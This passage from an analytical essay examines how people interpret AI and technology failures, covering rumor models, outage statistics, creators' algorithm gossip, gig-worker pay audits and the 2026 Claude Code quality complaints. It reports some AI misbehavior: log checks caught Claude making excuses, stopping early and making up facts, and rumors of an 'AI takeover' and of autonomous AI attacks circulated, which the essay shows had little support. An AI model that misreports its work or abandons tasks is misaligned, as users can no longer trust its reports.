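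Nobody has tested Rosnow's theory properly on the outages. That would require asking the same people how anxious they were, what they believed and what they passed on. Counts of posts measure only what people shared online, not what they said in person, for example in an airport queue.

In *Rumor Psychology* (2007), Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia argue that rumors help the people who share them make sense of an unclear situation and manage a threat. People make sense of events by looking for a cause, and they manage a threat either by doing something about it or by finding a way to feel better.

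A single hidden cause is attractive on both counts. Someone who believes that one attack caused all the November outages needs one explanation instead of eight, and has some idea of what to expect. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that seeing the failures together "gives people a sense of helplessness". Some people responded by preparing. Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026), an essay by an information scientist, cites a Washington Post report that Americans who feared a collapse of infrastructure were stocking up on emergency supplies. They needn't all have believed in a conspiracy, since keeping extra water and batteries is a sensible response to a long outage, whatever its cause.

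### A blackout scheduled for Tuesday

A more specific rumor held that the world's internet and banks would shut down on November 17. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24 traced the rumor to a nationwide test of the emergency alert system, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency had scheduled for 2:20 that afternoon.

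An anonymous account called Whale News Daily turned this into a prediction that people would wake up to find their bank balances at zero, and urged followers to move their cryptocurrency to an offline device. Short videos in French, Russian and other languages then connected the prediction to the Microsoft outage. The story became vaguer on Facebook, where one video with over 57,000 likes mentioned an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown and an "AI takeover" as possibilities.

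The rumor served both of DiFonzo and Bordia's functions by explaining the recent failures and giving people advice on how to protect themselves. The cryptocurrency advice also benefited anyone who wanted more people to hold cryptocurrency, though that doesn't prove a motive.

People added AI to this rumor late, as one of several possible disasters. A person who liked the video may have been worried about AI, the power grid or their savings, so the likes don't show how many people expected an AI system to act on its own.

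The global blackout didn't happen, but Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had failures on November 17, which believers could easily count as partial confirmation. Although the specific prediction that bank accounts would be at zero was plainly wrong by the next morning, the vague prediction that something big would happen to technology was almost impossible to refute.

### How far a rumor travels

The theories so far concern why people start or repeat a rumor. In 1964 the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall published a model of how far a rumor then spreads. It resembles epidemic models, except that people stop spreading a rumor because of whom they meet, not because they recover after a certain time.

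The model divides a population into *ignorants*, who haven't heard the rumor, *spreaders*, who are passing it on, and *stiflers*, who have heard it but no longer repeat it. People meet at random, and each meeting follows a simple rule:

- If a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader.
- If two spreaders meet, both realize that the rumor is old news and become stiflers.
- If a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler.

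Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, which add up to 1. Ignorants meet spreaders at a rate proportional to *xy*, so in suitable units of time:

d*x*/d*t* = −*xy*

Spreaders gain the people whom ignorants lose, and they lose one of their own each time a spreader meets someone who already knows. Since the share who know is *y* + *z*, or 1 − *x*:

d*y*/d*t* = *xy* − *y*(1 − *x*) = *y*(2*x* − 1)

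The number of spreaders therefore grows as long as more than half the population hasn't heard the rumor, and shrinks after that. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time altogether:

d*y*/d*x* = 1/*x* − 2

If almost no one has heard the rumor at the start, the solution is *y* = 2(1 − *x*) + ln *x*, where *x* is the share of people who haven't heard it and *y* is the share spreading it. Spreading peaks when *x* is 0.5, at which point about 31% of people are spreading the rumor and 19% have already stopped. The rumor ends when *y* returns to zero at *x* ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of the population never hears it.

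This result is surprising because nobody in the model is skeptical, and spreaders tell everyone they meet who hasn't heard the rumor. The rumor dies out because spreaders keep meeting people who have already heard it. Doubling the rate at which people meet makes the rumor end sooner but still leaves 20% of people who never hear it.

The figure depends on how easily people stop spreading the rumor. If spreaders stop only half the time when they meet someone who already knows it, about 6% of people never hear it. The figure also assumes a large population. In a clinic with 20 staff, a rumor could by chance die out after two conversations or reach everybody.

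In the model, stiflers go quiet because the rumor is stale, so it can disappear from conversation while everyone who heard it still believes it. An operator who sees complaints about its AI system die down can't assume users have changed their minds.

The November rumors violated several of the model's assumptions. One post can reach thousands of people at once, and platforms choose who sees it. The Kansas Press Association's essay argues that after someone watches one video questioning an outage, recommendation systems can lead them to increasingly elaborate ones. People in tightly linked groups may hear the same claim many times, while others never come across it.

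New events also made old rumors worth repeating. According to PeakMetrics, more than half of the posts about JPMorgan Chase's outage linked it to other recent failures. In the model, stiflers never start spreading a rumor again, but a person who had grown tired of talking about the Microsoft outage on Friday had a new reason to bring it up on Monday, when the bank's outage occurred.

### What the bots did

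Automated accounts break the rule about stopping. If even a small share of accounts never become stiflers, the model has no untouched 20%, because those accounts go on telling people until everyone has heard. (In practice, people can block them or simply never see their posts.)

PeakMetrics estimated that suspected bots wrote roughly 30% of the social media posts promoting conspiracy theories about six outages. The share was 26% for the Microsoft outage, 34% for Workday's and 31% for one at Bank of America. Suspected bots also wrote 28% of the posts that linked JPMorgan Chase's outage to other disruptions. During the Microsoft outage, they shared identical posts claiming it was connected to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay.

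These numbers don't show that bots created the suspicion. If bots wrote 30% of the conspiratorial posts, other accounts wrote 70%. In the Workday figures, bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts, but they also wrote 27% of the posts that had nothing to do with conspiracy theories.

Sabin writes that bot networks "manufacture panic" when technology failures lack good explanations. The data support only the claim that bots repeated theories already circulating. They don't show how many people saw or believed the bots' posts. PeakMetrics also had to guess which accounts were automated. The number of posts is a poor guide to how many people hold a view, as on Moltbook, where a handful of accounts wrote a large share of the comments.

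The bots' owners may not have cared about the outages. PeakMetrics told Sabin that most of the activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms". The company saw a small number of accounts tied to foreign state media but couldn't say how many of the bots had such ties.

Prominent people spread the suspicion under their own names. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages weren't connected. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was more careful. He said it was unclear whether infrastructure problems explained all the outages or whether the causes included "some malignant activity", and he asked for briefings.

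### What the polls measured

Polls show better than posts how many people were suspicious. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* surveyed 1,050 likely US voters on November 18, 19 and 22. Forty-six percent thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. The margin of sampling error was 3 percentage points.

This is a large share, given that officials had repeatedly said there was no evidence of an attack. But the result concerns a coordinated cyberattack, not AI. The 46% would include someone who blamed Russian hackers, but it might not include someone who thought SMART had malfunctioned, since a malfunction isn't an attack. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people believed an AI system had acted on its own.

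Also, none of the reported answers clearly fits someone who thinks the outages had a common cause but weren't coordinated. If several organizations hurried to install the same security fix and some broke their own systems, that would be neither an attack nor a pure coincidence. A respondent who believed this would have had to choose the nearest answer or say they weren't sure.

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) also found that 65% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. But people can worry about cyberattacks and still accept that a faulty router grounded flights, so their worry doesn't show what they think caused an outage.

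Whether the two-thirds were right depends on the period they had in mind. Downdetector, a service that collects reports of technical problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. But Walker also reports that Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The two counts can diverge because a failure at Microsoft can produce more complaints than several failures at smaller companies, and people who have been reading about outages may be quicker to report one.

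### How often chance produces a cluster

Hawley's remark raises the question of how often several unrelated major outages would fall in the same week, which arithmetic can help answer.

At Downdetector's typical rate of five per 30 days, the average week has 5 × 7/30, or about 1.17, major outages. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a week follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events. The probability of exactly *k* outages is:

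*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *λ* is the weekly average and *k*! is *k* multiplied by every whole number below it.

| Major outages in a week | Share of weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| One | 36.3% |
| Two | 21.2% |
| Three or more | 11.3% |

About one week in nine, or roughly six a year, would have three or more major outages by chance. The chance of at least one such week in a year is over 99%. People would find clusters even more often, because they can notice them in any seven days in a row, not just calendar weeks. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies".

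However, the calculation counts all major outages equally, although a nationwide halt to flights is far rarer than a failed app. The previous halt was in January 2023. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, but outages might be more common when companies install more updates or when a holiday brings heavy traffic.

Whether the outages look suspicious depends on which ones are counted. Walker's three major outages in 30 days would be unremarkable even if they had all come in one week. But the public was looking at a longer list, with eight failures between November 11 and 17 if Workday is included. At an average of 1.17 a week, eight or more in a week would happen by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. Anyone who compared that count with the average would conclude that Hawley was right.

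That comparison isn't fair, because the eight failures don't all meet whatever standard produces the typical five. Marriott's sign-in problems and a classified network that the public can't use probably wouldn't count as major outages on a site that collects complaints from the public. A fair comparison would also count equally small failures in ordinary weeks, most of which never make the news. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that "no one notices when things go right". People also overlook many small failures until they have a reason to list them.

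The calculation's most important assumption is that outages are independent. They may instead cluster because they share a cause, in which case the 11% is too low. Outages can share a cause without a plot or an AI system behind them, because companies rent computing from the same few suppliers, run the same software and often hear about the same security flaws on the same day. The calculation shows that a cluster is weak evidence of a connection, but it doesn't rule one out, and some of these failures probably were connected.

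### The part that was true

In October 2026, AI tools helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In mid-November, a security startup said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language. Organizations hurried to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Installing a fix means changing a working system, sometimes an old one that few people fully understand, and hurried changes are more likely to break something.

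Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the NSA's outage happened because some systems did "not come back up" after the patching that followed the PHP alert. The agency had mentioned only routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since organizations often install fixes during scheduled maintenance. On November 24, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, also blamed recent banking glitches on security patching in response to AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

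A broader version of this explanation had less support. The Washington Sun reported that banks and the NSA had told Congress that fixes for AI-found flaws were behind the outages. One congressional official told the paper that organizations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated the claim with the word "reportedly". Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from November 18, noted that the Sun's story relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. It rated two of the three claims it examined unproven and the third misleading.

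Clayton and Moynihan spoke on the record, so the explanation is now considerably stronger for the NSA and some banks, but it doesn't extend to every outage. The FAA attributed its outage to excess traffic on an old network. Microsoft blamed a fix it had begun deploying months earlier, without saying what the fix was for. Fong-Jones thought the failures she had seen were an old problem, in which one overloaded part shifts its work to others until they fail too, and had nothing to do with AI.

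"AI caused the outages" could therefore mean several things, and the evidence for each is different:

| Claim | What the AI system would have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SMART grounded the flights | Interfered with air traffic control | The FAA traced the excess traffic to two sites and says SMART doesn't feed the control system |
| AI agents attacked the companies | Broken in and disrupted services, on their own or for hackers | Officials and companies said they had no evidence of any cyberattack |
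| AI-written code broke something | Written faulty code, which people or other software then put to use | Mullin suggested it, but the stated causes don't mention it |
| Rushed fixes for AI-found flaws broke something | Found flaws before the outage | Clayton said so of the NSA, and Moynihan of recent banking glitches |

The second claim credits AI with the most autonomy and has the least support. The last claim does not require any AI autonomy during the outage, because people decided to install the fixes and chose how quickly to do it. But it would also be wrong to say that AI had nothing to do with any of the outages, because if AI had not found the flaws, people would have had less to fix in a hurry.

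News headlines tended to omit these distinctions. The text of *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) explained that the reported cause was updates meant to stop future attacks, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have pictured an AI system shutting down a bank. On November 17 Fortune ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under attack from rogue AI". The next day it published *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), which attributed some of the failures to people installing fixes that had gone wrong.

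## How dependent groups pool evidence and test their suspicions

Most people who speculated about the November outages had only headlines as evidence. People who use the same system at work every day can compare what it did to each of them, and one question to a colleague may rule out several explanations. Suppose the clinic's receptionist learns that three unrelated clinics with the same scheduling assistant also had appointments moved on Monday night. This makes the office manager's theory about someone at the sister clinic much less likely and the nurse's theory about an unannounced update more likely.

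### Gossip among video creators

YouTube's recommendation system strongly affects the income of people who make videos for a living. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, followed British beauty vloggers (video bloggers) for three years and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people in the industry around them, such as talent agents. Bishop uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and tactics that creators work out together to keep their videos visible and their income steady.

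A vlogger whose views fall can't tell whether the cause is YouTube or a dull video, so vloggers message one another to ask, "are you having a terrible week too?" If several channels drop at once, dull videos are an unlikely explanation. YouTube may have changed something, but a sunny weekend could also lower everyone's views.

Some tests were more deliberate. Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the subscription box, the page that had always shown subscribers every new video from the channels they followed. Carly Rowena, a fitness vlogger, polled her Instagram followers on whether a recent video had appeared in their subscription boxes. Rachel Levin, an American vlogger, asked her followers to tweet screenshots of their boxes from about noon that day, and they sent 41 images, many of them irrelevant. Screenshots are better evidence than poll answers,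 because a fan who says "I didn't see it" may not have looked. YouTube did not officially confirm a change, but Bishop found evidence of one among the images.

What a group can learn depends on whom it lets in. Full-time vloggers had closed Facebook groups. The Internet Creators Guild, an association, sent its members a log of suspected platform changes, but many vloggers couldn't afford the fee of $75 to $500 a year. The vloggers who reported good experiences with the algorithm were often white and middle-class. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, believed that YouTube promoted white creators over others, but she couldn't establish this from her own channel. A closed group of similar people would also have had trouble testing it, because they would have had nobody different to compare themselves with.

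Gossip can also change the thing it describes. Several women told Bishop they made beauty videos because they had heard these did well, and one who mainly covered books said her occasional beauty videos got five times the views. If enough creators act on such a belief, there will be more beauty videos, and more successful ones, whatever the algorithm favors.

Groups sometimes correct their members. *Algorithmic anthropomorphizing, platform gossip, and backlashes* (2025) examines a Reddit forum for new YouTubers, who often described the algorithm as if it had human qualities and a will of its own. Other members frequently objected that the algorithm was a technical system and told them to work on their videos.

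### An argument about shadowbanning

The best-known suspicion on Instagram is that the platform shadowbans users, secretly limiting how many people see their posts. For *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Kelley Cotter interviewed 17 influencers and studied what others wrote online about the dispute over it. Cotter introduced the term "black box gaslighting" for when a platform uses its perceived authority over its algorithm to make users doubt what they know about it. The platform knows far more than its users but chooses to tell them only part of the truth.

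The dispute was partly about what counts as shadowbanning. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) notes that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged reducing the reach of some posts under "borderline content" policies, and that critics call this shadowbanning. A company that defines the word as secretly hiding a person's whole account can sincerely deny shadowbanning while doing what its users complain about. Instagram has also blamed "technical glitches" when accounts temporarily disappeared, according to *Making sense of glitches*. That explanation could be true for only some of the accounts.

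Instagram later added a tool, Account Status, that shows users when their posts can't be recommended to people who don't follow them. The tool confirms that such limits exist, but they may not have caused every drop in reach that users had blamed on them.

### Pay records from Shipt

In the summer of 2020, the shopping and delivery app Shipt changed the algorithm that set its workers' pay, according to the Internet Health Report (2022). A shopper who suspected a pay cut would have had trouble checking it alone, because orders differ and pay varies anyway. In *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the Shipt Calculator, which they built with worker groups so that shoppers could pool their pay records. Shoppers submitted their data by texting a bot.

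Willy Solis of the Gig Workers Collective led the study, which collected data from over a hundred workers. According to Waag's *The Shipt Calculator*, the study found that the change had cut pay for most and raised it for a minority.

A pattern like this is almost invisible to individuals. If one friend gets a raise and another gets a cut, each could put the other's experience down to luck. An average can hide the pattern too. Suppose 100 shoppers start with equal pay, and 60 lose 10% while 40 gain 14%. The average falls by only 0.4%, so the company could accurately say that average pay had barely changed.

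Pay records are also much better evidence than shoppers' memories of having been paid more. But the shoppers were volunteers, and those whose pay had fallen had more reason to take part. The audit is therefore more reliable as evidence that many shoppers lost money than as an estimate of the share of all Shipt shoppers who did.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used records contributed by drivers to study Uber's pay over time. Their project drew on the idea of auditing companies through data subject access requests, which people have a legal right to use to obtain the data a company holds about them. These requests could give researchers fuller records than screenshots do, although the records would still depend on who volunteers.

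### The complaints about Claude Code

In early 2026, many programmers began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. They swapped anecdotes, benchmark scores and prompts to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. A popular theory was that Anthropic had secretly "nerfed" (weakened) Claude to cut costs or free up computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing.

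They had some reason to suspect this. On March 26, Anthropic had made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy times because demand was growing. VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before.

On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session logs to GitHub, where users report faults in Claude Code. The analysis also appears in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which says that Claude wrote it using one developer's data.

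Claude writes out its reasoning before acting, and Anthropic began hiding that reasoning from users in March. The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a digital signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the reasoning were available, the two lengths were closely correlated (0.971).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
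| Estimated median length of reasoning | 2,200 characters (January 30 to February 8) | 600 characters (from March 12) |
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 (January 30 to February 12) | 2.0 (March 8 to 23) |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Times an automatic check caught Claude making excuses or stopping early | 0 (before March 8) | 173 (March 8 to 25) |

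These are large differences in what Claude did, not in how the user felt about it. But the developer had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to more than five in early March, across ten projects. Requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The new way of working may have caused some of the change in Claude's behavior.

The reading figures also have a problem. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the first week of the logs and 6.3 in the second. Both weeks are in the analysis's "good period", but the drop between them is larger than the drop blamed on Anthropic.

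The automatic check is the weakest measure in the table. It searched for phrases such as "known issue" and "should I continue", each of which the developer had added after a specific incident. A list built from the bad period's incidents will find more matches in that period. Running the finished list over the older logs would have been a fairer test. The check also flagged Claude whenever it called a fault "pre-existing", even if the fault really was.

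The analysis ends with a plea from Claude to restore its ability to think. An industry analyst asked Claude about the controversy and got the answer that the "secret nerfing" story was overstated. Neither statement is much use as evidence, because Claude has no access to Anthropic's decisions.

### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied within days under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He also named two changes that could have affected the length of the reasoning. On February 9 Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and on March 3 it had lowered the default effort setting to medium.

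The display change can't explain the main finding, because the estimated length had already fallen by 67% in late February, when the logs still contained all the reasoning. Adaptive thinking is a much better explanation, since the analysis's baseline for reasoning ended on February 8, the day before adaptive thinking became the default.

Cherny replied "This is false" on X to the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, another employee, said the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand.

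Other users then supplied five transcripts that Anthropic could look up. After reading them, bcherny reported that the effort setting had been high throughout, so the lower default wasn't to blame. In the turns where Claude had made up facts, such as a software version, it had done no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allowing too little reasoning and suggested turning the feature off. One user who tried this still got poor results. Five transcripts were too few to show how common the fault was, but they gave Anthropic specific errors to investigate, rather than just a feeling that Claude had gotten worse.

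Claims on social media were often less careful. One viral post presented the estimated 67% drop in the length of Claude's reasoning as a measure of how much "dumber" it was. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and took this as proof that the model was "nerfed". But the earlier test had 6 tasks and the later one had 30. Paul Calcraft, a researcher outside both companies, said the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4% on the six tasks in both tests.

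### Three changes

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

The lower effort setting was one of them. On March 4 (Cherny had said March 3), Anthropic changed the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort. A message in the product explained the change, and users could reverse it, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app could not. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

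Another change was a bug in how Claude Code handled idle sessions, which Anthropic introduced on March 26 and fixed on April 10. It worked as follows:

1. A user left a session idle for more than an hour. By then Anthropic's temporary copy of the conversation had expired, so the system would have to process the whole conversation again.
2. To make this cheaper and faster, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, then keep all new reasoning as usual.
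3. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block.
4. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even its reasoning from that task.
5. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It repeated itself and used odd tools.

Anthropic believes the deletions also made users' allowances run out faster, because the system had to keep reprocessing text. The agent could easily seem lazy or stubborn to users when it was actually missing its own notes.

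The remaining change was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic added it on April 16, along with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of tests. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

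InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis as a close match for these causes, but the dates fit less well. The logs end on April 1, so the word limit can't have affected them, and the idle-session bug was present for only their last week. None of the three changes can explain the problems in February. Adaptive thinking or the developer's own work might explain them, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

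### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Each change affected different users at different times, so together the users' reports looked like vague, general complaints. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The idle-session bug was particularly hard to find, and Anthropic took more than a week to identify its cause. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Many Anthropic employees also used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

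Engineers treated idle sessions as unusual, but for some customers they were normal. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and had closed dozens more a few days earlier. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. One of the main advantages of pooling users' reports is that a group of users covers far more working habits than a company's test suite does. Anthropic credited people who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

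Something similar had happened in 2025, when three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another corrupted the text as Claude produced it, and the third was a bug in the software that prepares the models to run on Google's chips. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing.

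Anthropic's tests missed these faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users had not reported them. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports and denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand. Users in 2026 therefore had good reason to believe that a real fault could escape Anthropic's tests. The precedent gave less support to the theory that the company was lowering quality on purpose.

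### Which claims held up

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first replies. These users were right that something had gone wrong, but some of their claims were better than others.

| What users claimed | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse for many users | Confirmed | Anthropic found three causes |
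| Claude forgot what it was doing | Confirmed | The idle-session bug deleted its earlier reasoning |
| Allowances ran out faster | Confirmed | Anthropic had tightened limits at busy times, and it blames the bug for some of the other reports |
| Anthropic had shortened how long it stored conversations for quick reuse | Confirmed | An employee said the change was deliberate but denied that it made the product worse |
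| Claude's reasoning had shrunk by two thirds by late February | Unconfirmed | The estimate comes from one developer's logs |
| The underlying model had become weaker | Unconfirmed | Anthropic says that only the software around it had changed |
| Anthropic was saving computing power | Unconfirmed | Lower effort does save it, but Anthropic denies that this was the reason |
| The quality of Claude's code had fallen by 47% | Unconfirmed | A security company measured this, but Nolan gives no sample size |
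| The word limit remained after April 20 | Unconfirmed | InfoQ cites one Reddit user |
| Anthropic told nobody that it had lowered the effort setting | Contradicted | It used a message in the product and a public list of changes |
| Hiding Claude's reasoning made it shorter | Contradicted | The estimated length fell before Anthropic began hiding it |
| BridgeMind's benchmark proved a large decline | Contradicted | Most of the tasks in the second test were new |

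The word "secretly" covers several different situations. Anthropic announced the effort setting, although many users missed the announcement. It didn't know about the idle-session bug, so it couldn't have been keeping it secret. (Changes that an operator makes knowingly without telling users raise a separate question about disclosure.)

Anthropic is also the source of most of the confirmations and the main denials. Its admissions of mistakes are more credible than its denials of bad motives, which outsiders still can't check.

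### How many tasks it takes to notice

Suppose an agent used to complete 80% of its tasks and now completes 75%. The standard formula for the number of tasks needed to detect this is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and *n* is the number of tasks needed both before and after the change. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 if it should detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. So:

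*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

A person who gives the agent ten tasks a day would need about 109 working days before the change and another 109 after it. A hundred such people who pooled their results could collect as many in just over a day before the change and just over a day after it.

People usually form an opinion before they have seen 1,090 tasks. If someone compares one batch of 20 tasks with the next, the second batch will do worse 42% of the time even if nothing has changed. If the success rate has dropped from 80% to 75%, the second batch will do worse 58% of the time. A worse second batch is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, since it multiplies the odds of one by less than 1.4.

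One person can notice a much larger change, since detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes fewer than 40 tasks on each side of the change. Someone who often returned to idle sessions might well have seen a drop this large, while a colleague who never did could honestly say that Claude was fine.

Pooling can even hide such a fault. Suppose a bug lowers success from 80% to 50%, but only in the 5% of tasks that follow an idle period. The overall rate falls from 80% to 78.5%, and detecting that drop would take about 11,500 tasks from before the bug and as many from after. Users who recorded idle times could find the bug with a few dozen post-idle tasks. Recording more details about each task may therefore help more than collecting thousands of additional tasks.

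The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same session often succeed or fail together. If each session has ten tasks and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the group needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many tasks, or about 3,050 before and after.

Detecting a small difference between models takes a very large sample. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Reliably telling those rates apart would take about 39,000 tasks per model.

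Laurenzo's analysis had plenty of data. The share of edits that Claude made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, which chance can't plausibly explain. But nearly all of the evidence came from one developer whose work had changed. Logs from 50 developers with different habits would have been more convincing, even with far fewer sessions from each.

### What pooling doesn't cure

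People who notice a problem are more likely to post about it than people who notice an improvement. Suppose 100,000 users each compare two batches of 20 tasks, and the agent hasn't changed. About 42,000 will see it do worse the second time, and another 42,000 will see it do better. If one in a hundred of the disappointed users and one in a thousand of the pleased ones post about it, a forum will receive about 420 complaints and 42 compliments. Many of the complaints will accurately describe what happened, but together they will give the false impression that the agent got worse.

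Forums about AI lean negative. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and similar systems from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts whose sentiment they classified, 38% were negative and 20% positive. The study doesn't measure how satisfied users who never posted were. Anthropic's reputation improved over the period, but 27% of posts about it were still negative by late 2025, so anyone looking for complaints about Claude could have found them even in a good month. A sudden rise in complaints above the usual level is better evidence than the number of complaints, although a viral post can also cause a rise.

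Shared expectations also affect what people notice. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, one developer said they automatically interrupted Claude whenever its reasoning included the word "pragmatic", because they took it as a sign of a bad fix. Another replied that some of the faults Claude had called pre-existing in their projects had in fact been there before. Once a group agrees on the warning signs, its members find them more often, and they may stop checking whether the work was bad.

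Expectations can also lead people to keep a theory despite contrary evidence. Many users believed that Claude did worse at busy times, and the log analysis tested this. After Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning, the estimated length of that reasoning was 17.7% lower outside working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The analysis then cited short reasoning at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. and suggested that evening internet use was the cause. That may be right, but anyone who searches 24 hours of the day for a pattern will usually find one, so the new explanation needed to be tested on new data.

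Axios raises another possibility: users had grown used to Claude and begun to see its flaws. Pooling reports wouldn't correct this, because people who started using a model at about the same time could become disillusioned together. Some developers who used the same models through other companies' products also complained that the models had become worse, and none of Anthropic's three changes could have caused that.

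A group can reduce these problems by deciding what to count before it looks and running the same set of tasks every week, whether or not anyone is complaining. It also needs reports from people who noticed nothing. If the receptionist asks other clinics whether their assistant has been acting strangely, she will mostly hear from those that think it has. She would learn more by asking every clinic how many appointments moved overnight on each of the last 30 nights, including nights when none did.

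## How beliefs about autonomy change reliance

Whatever the receptionist learns from the other clinics, she still has to decide tonight what to do about the assistant. She can leave it running, check its work in the morning, or ask the office manager to remove its permission to move appointments. These are forms of reliance, which is what people do with a system, as distinct from trust, which is what they feel about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, treats trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm.

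In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what people intend to do, but circumstances can keep them from acting on those intentions. An operator who trusts a machine may not have time to switch it on, and the clinic's nurse may distrust the assistant but follow its schedule because there is no other.

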